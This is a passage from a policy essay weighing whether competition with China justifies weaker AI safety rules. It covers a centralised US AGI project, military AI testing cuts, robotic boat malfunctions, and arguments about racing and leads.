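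The government could go further and run frontier AI development itself, as the congressional commission on China proposed in 2024. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the government might be able to do this without nationalising any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make firms accept contracts for national defence and control the supply of essential materials and services. If these include computing power, the government could leave other projects with too little of it to compete. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this, but Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic shows that officials have considered applying the Act to AI.

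A single project would end the race between American labs, but a Chinese project would still be a rival. In Gan's formula, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes about 8.3 percent of cumulative hazard. With just one lab, the figure falls to 0.25 percent. With two racers and Gan's other values unchanged, it is about 4.3 percent, so each would still be much more hurried than under a common rule. That calculation treats the prize as commercial, and the two governments might race harder if they saw it as military supremacy.

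Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the choice in more detail. Merging the labs would pool their computing power and could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response or try harder to steal the model's weights. A government project might also be slower and less inventive than several companies. If its purpose was to beat China, leaders would find it politically harder to pause even with a comfortable lead. This worry has a precedent, since the Manhattan Project sped up after American officers learned that Germany had no large bomb programme.

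Several companies also have safety incentives that a single project would lack. They have a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation could reduce racing between them without a merger. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would put so much power in a few hands and could make a coup easier, but it stresses that the answer is very uncertain.

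The security argument for a state project is stronger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined foreign government without state help. A merged project would have fewer systems to guard and better access to government security experts, but it would also be a more attractive target. The government could instead help several companies meet a high security standard.

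Hastings-Woodhouse does not take a position on whether to centralise, but proposes ways to make a government project safer:

- a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the training of a new model
- emergency pauses that either leaders or technical staff can start
- a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks
- a channel for dissent that must resolve a concern and not merely record it

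This is a good design. Like the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, it gives a veto to people outside the chain of command. But the Navy adopted SUBSAFE only after losing the submarine *Thresher*, and the Atomic Energy Commission supervised its own weapons factories for decades. A government that set up an AI project to win a race might be reluctant to create a board that could stop the project. Such a project would almost certainly publish less than the labs do now, whether it sped them up or slowed them down.

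### How armed forces test their own AI

Armed forces have reasons to want reliable equipment, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that military specifications often make it sturdier than commercial products. But militaries also accept accidents as part of the job. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, and accidents of all kinds caused almost a third of the deaths in the US armed forces.

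The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows that a military programme can skip safety tests because of funding pressure rather than foreign competition. Engineers planned 103 tests of a dangerous condition in which a rotor loses lift as it descends into its own disturbed air, but under schedule pressure they carried out only 33. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had been more important than doing all the testing they could.

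AI is harder to test than an aircraft, because machine-learning systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions in ways their designers did not foresee. In May 2025 Hegseth nevertheless cut the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 so that somebody other than a weapon's sponsor would check whether it worked. Hegseth said that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He did not mention a particular rival, so the cuts are weaker evidence about racing than the January memo. With fewer testers, the office will probably find and report fewer faults.

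Under the January memo, the newest AI models should also reach military users within 30 days of their public release. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find, so a 30-day deadline could put a model into military use before testers had found such capabilities, unless the lab had tested it for longer beforehand.

Robotic boats have already malfunctioned in Navy tests. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled during a test off California and another struck it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, a defence technology company, stopped responding to commands in another exercise, and that sailors warned of a risk to life.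 Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development.

Anduril has a point, because engineers learn little from a test in which nothing can go wrong. The failures would be more worrying if the Navy had sent the boats into service without fixing them. Still, the public learned about the accidents from journalists. Neither report shows that competition with China caused a particular fault, and the boats are a poor guide to how a frontier language model would fail, since their problems included broken communication between different companies' software.

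International rules might make it easier for every military to take more care, but they are developing slowly. The Science Diplomat reported that governments agreed in Geneva on November 21, 2026, to start drawing up rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, the same time Replicator's planners allowed for going from an announcement to thousands of machines. Governments have not decided whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The Geneva decision has not yet slowed any weapons programme or made governments disclose anything about one.

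### Does competition with China justify weaker rules?

The argument against safety rules is that if American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, China may get the most powerful AI first, and the world will be no safer. Rendall and colleagues name the Trump administration among those who make this argument. They also cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of these actors work for technology companies that would benefit from weaker rules.

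The argument may be right even if the people making it have an interest in it. In its best version, a lead is a safety measure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States room to slow down at the critical moment and work on alignment. This is consistent with the basic race model, in which a bigger lead allows more safety.

But a lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety work, and nothing forces it to. Rendall and colleagues object that the administration has promised "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for alignment. The June order reflects some concern about hacking, but not about losing control of the models. A lead may also be shorter than it looks. Hatz describes Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Ord infers that even with security as tight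 as at Los Alamos, rival AI teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end.

The danger of coming second depends on what the winner could do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. If so, the loser would keep its deterrent, and the race would be less decisive than many officials fear. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

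Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. She argues that the most dangerous period is when countries are unsure how close their rivals are, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and the American government's classified benchmark and unpublished framework suggest that racing governments won't be very open.

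The administration's own choices are hard to reconcile with the view that any delay is intolerable. It has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, barred one of the country's leading labs from military work, and taken that lab's best models off the market for 19 days. Each decision may be defensible, but an official who defends them can't also claim that the United States has no time for safety tests. Chinese companies face delays too, since China requires a security assessment, mainly to control political content, before they can offer many chatbots to the public.

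How strong the argument is also depends on the rule. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. A rule that stops all frontier training for three months would use up half the lead if China kept going. A 30-day test of a finished model would use up none of it, provided the lab kept training the next one. A rule that made labs protect their weights from theft might slow their research slightly but could preserve the lead, because a rival that steals a model catches up at once. Concern about China is therefore a reason to coordinate a long pause with other countries, but a poor reason to oppose testing, disclosure or better security.
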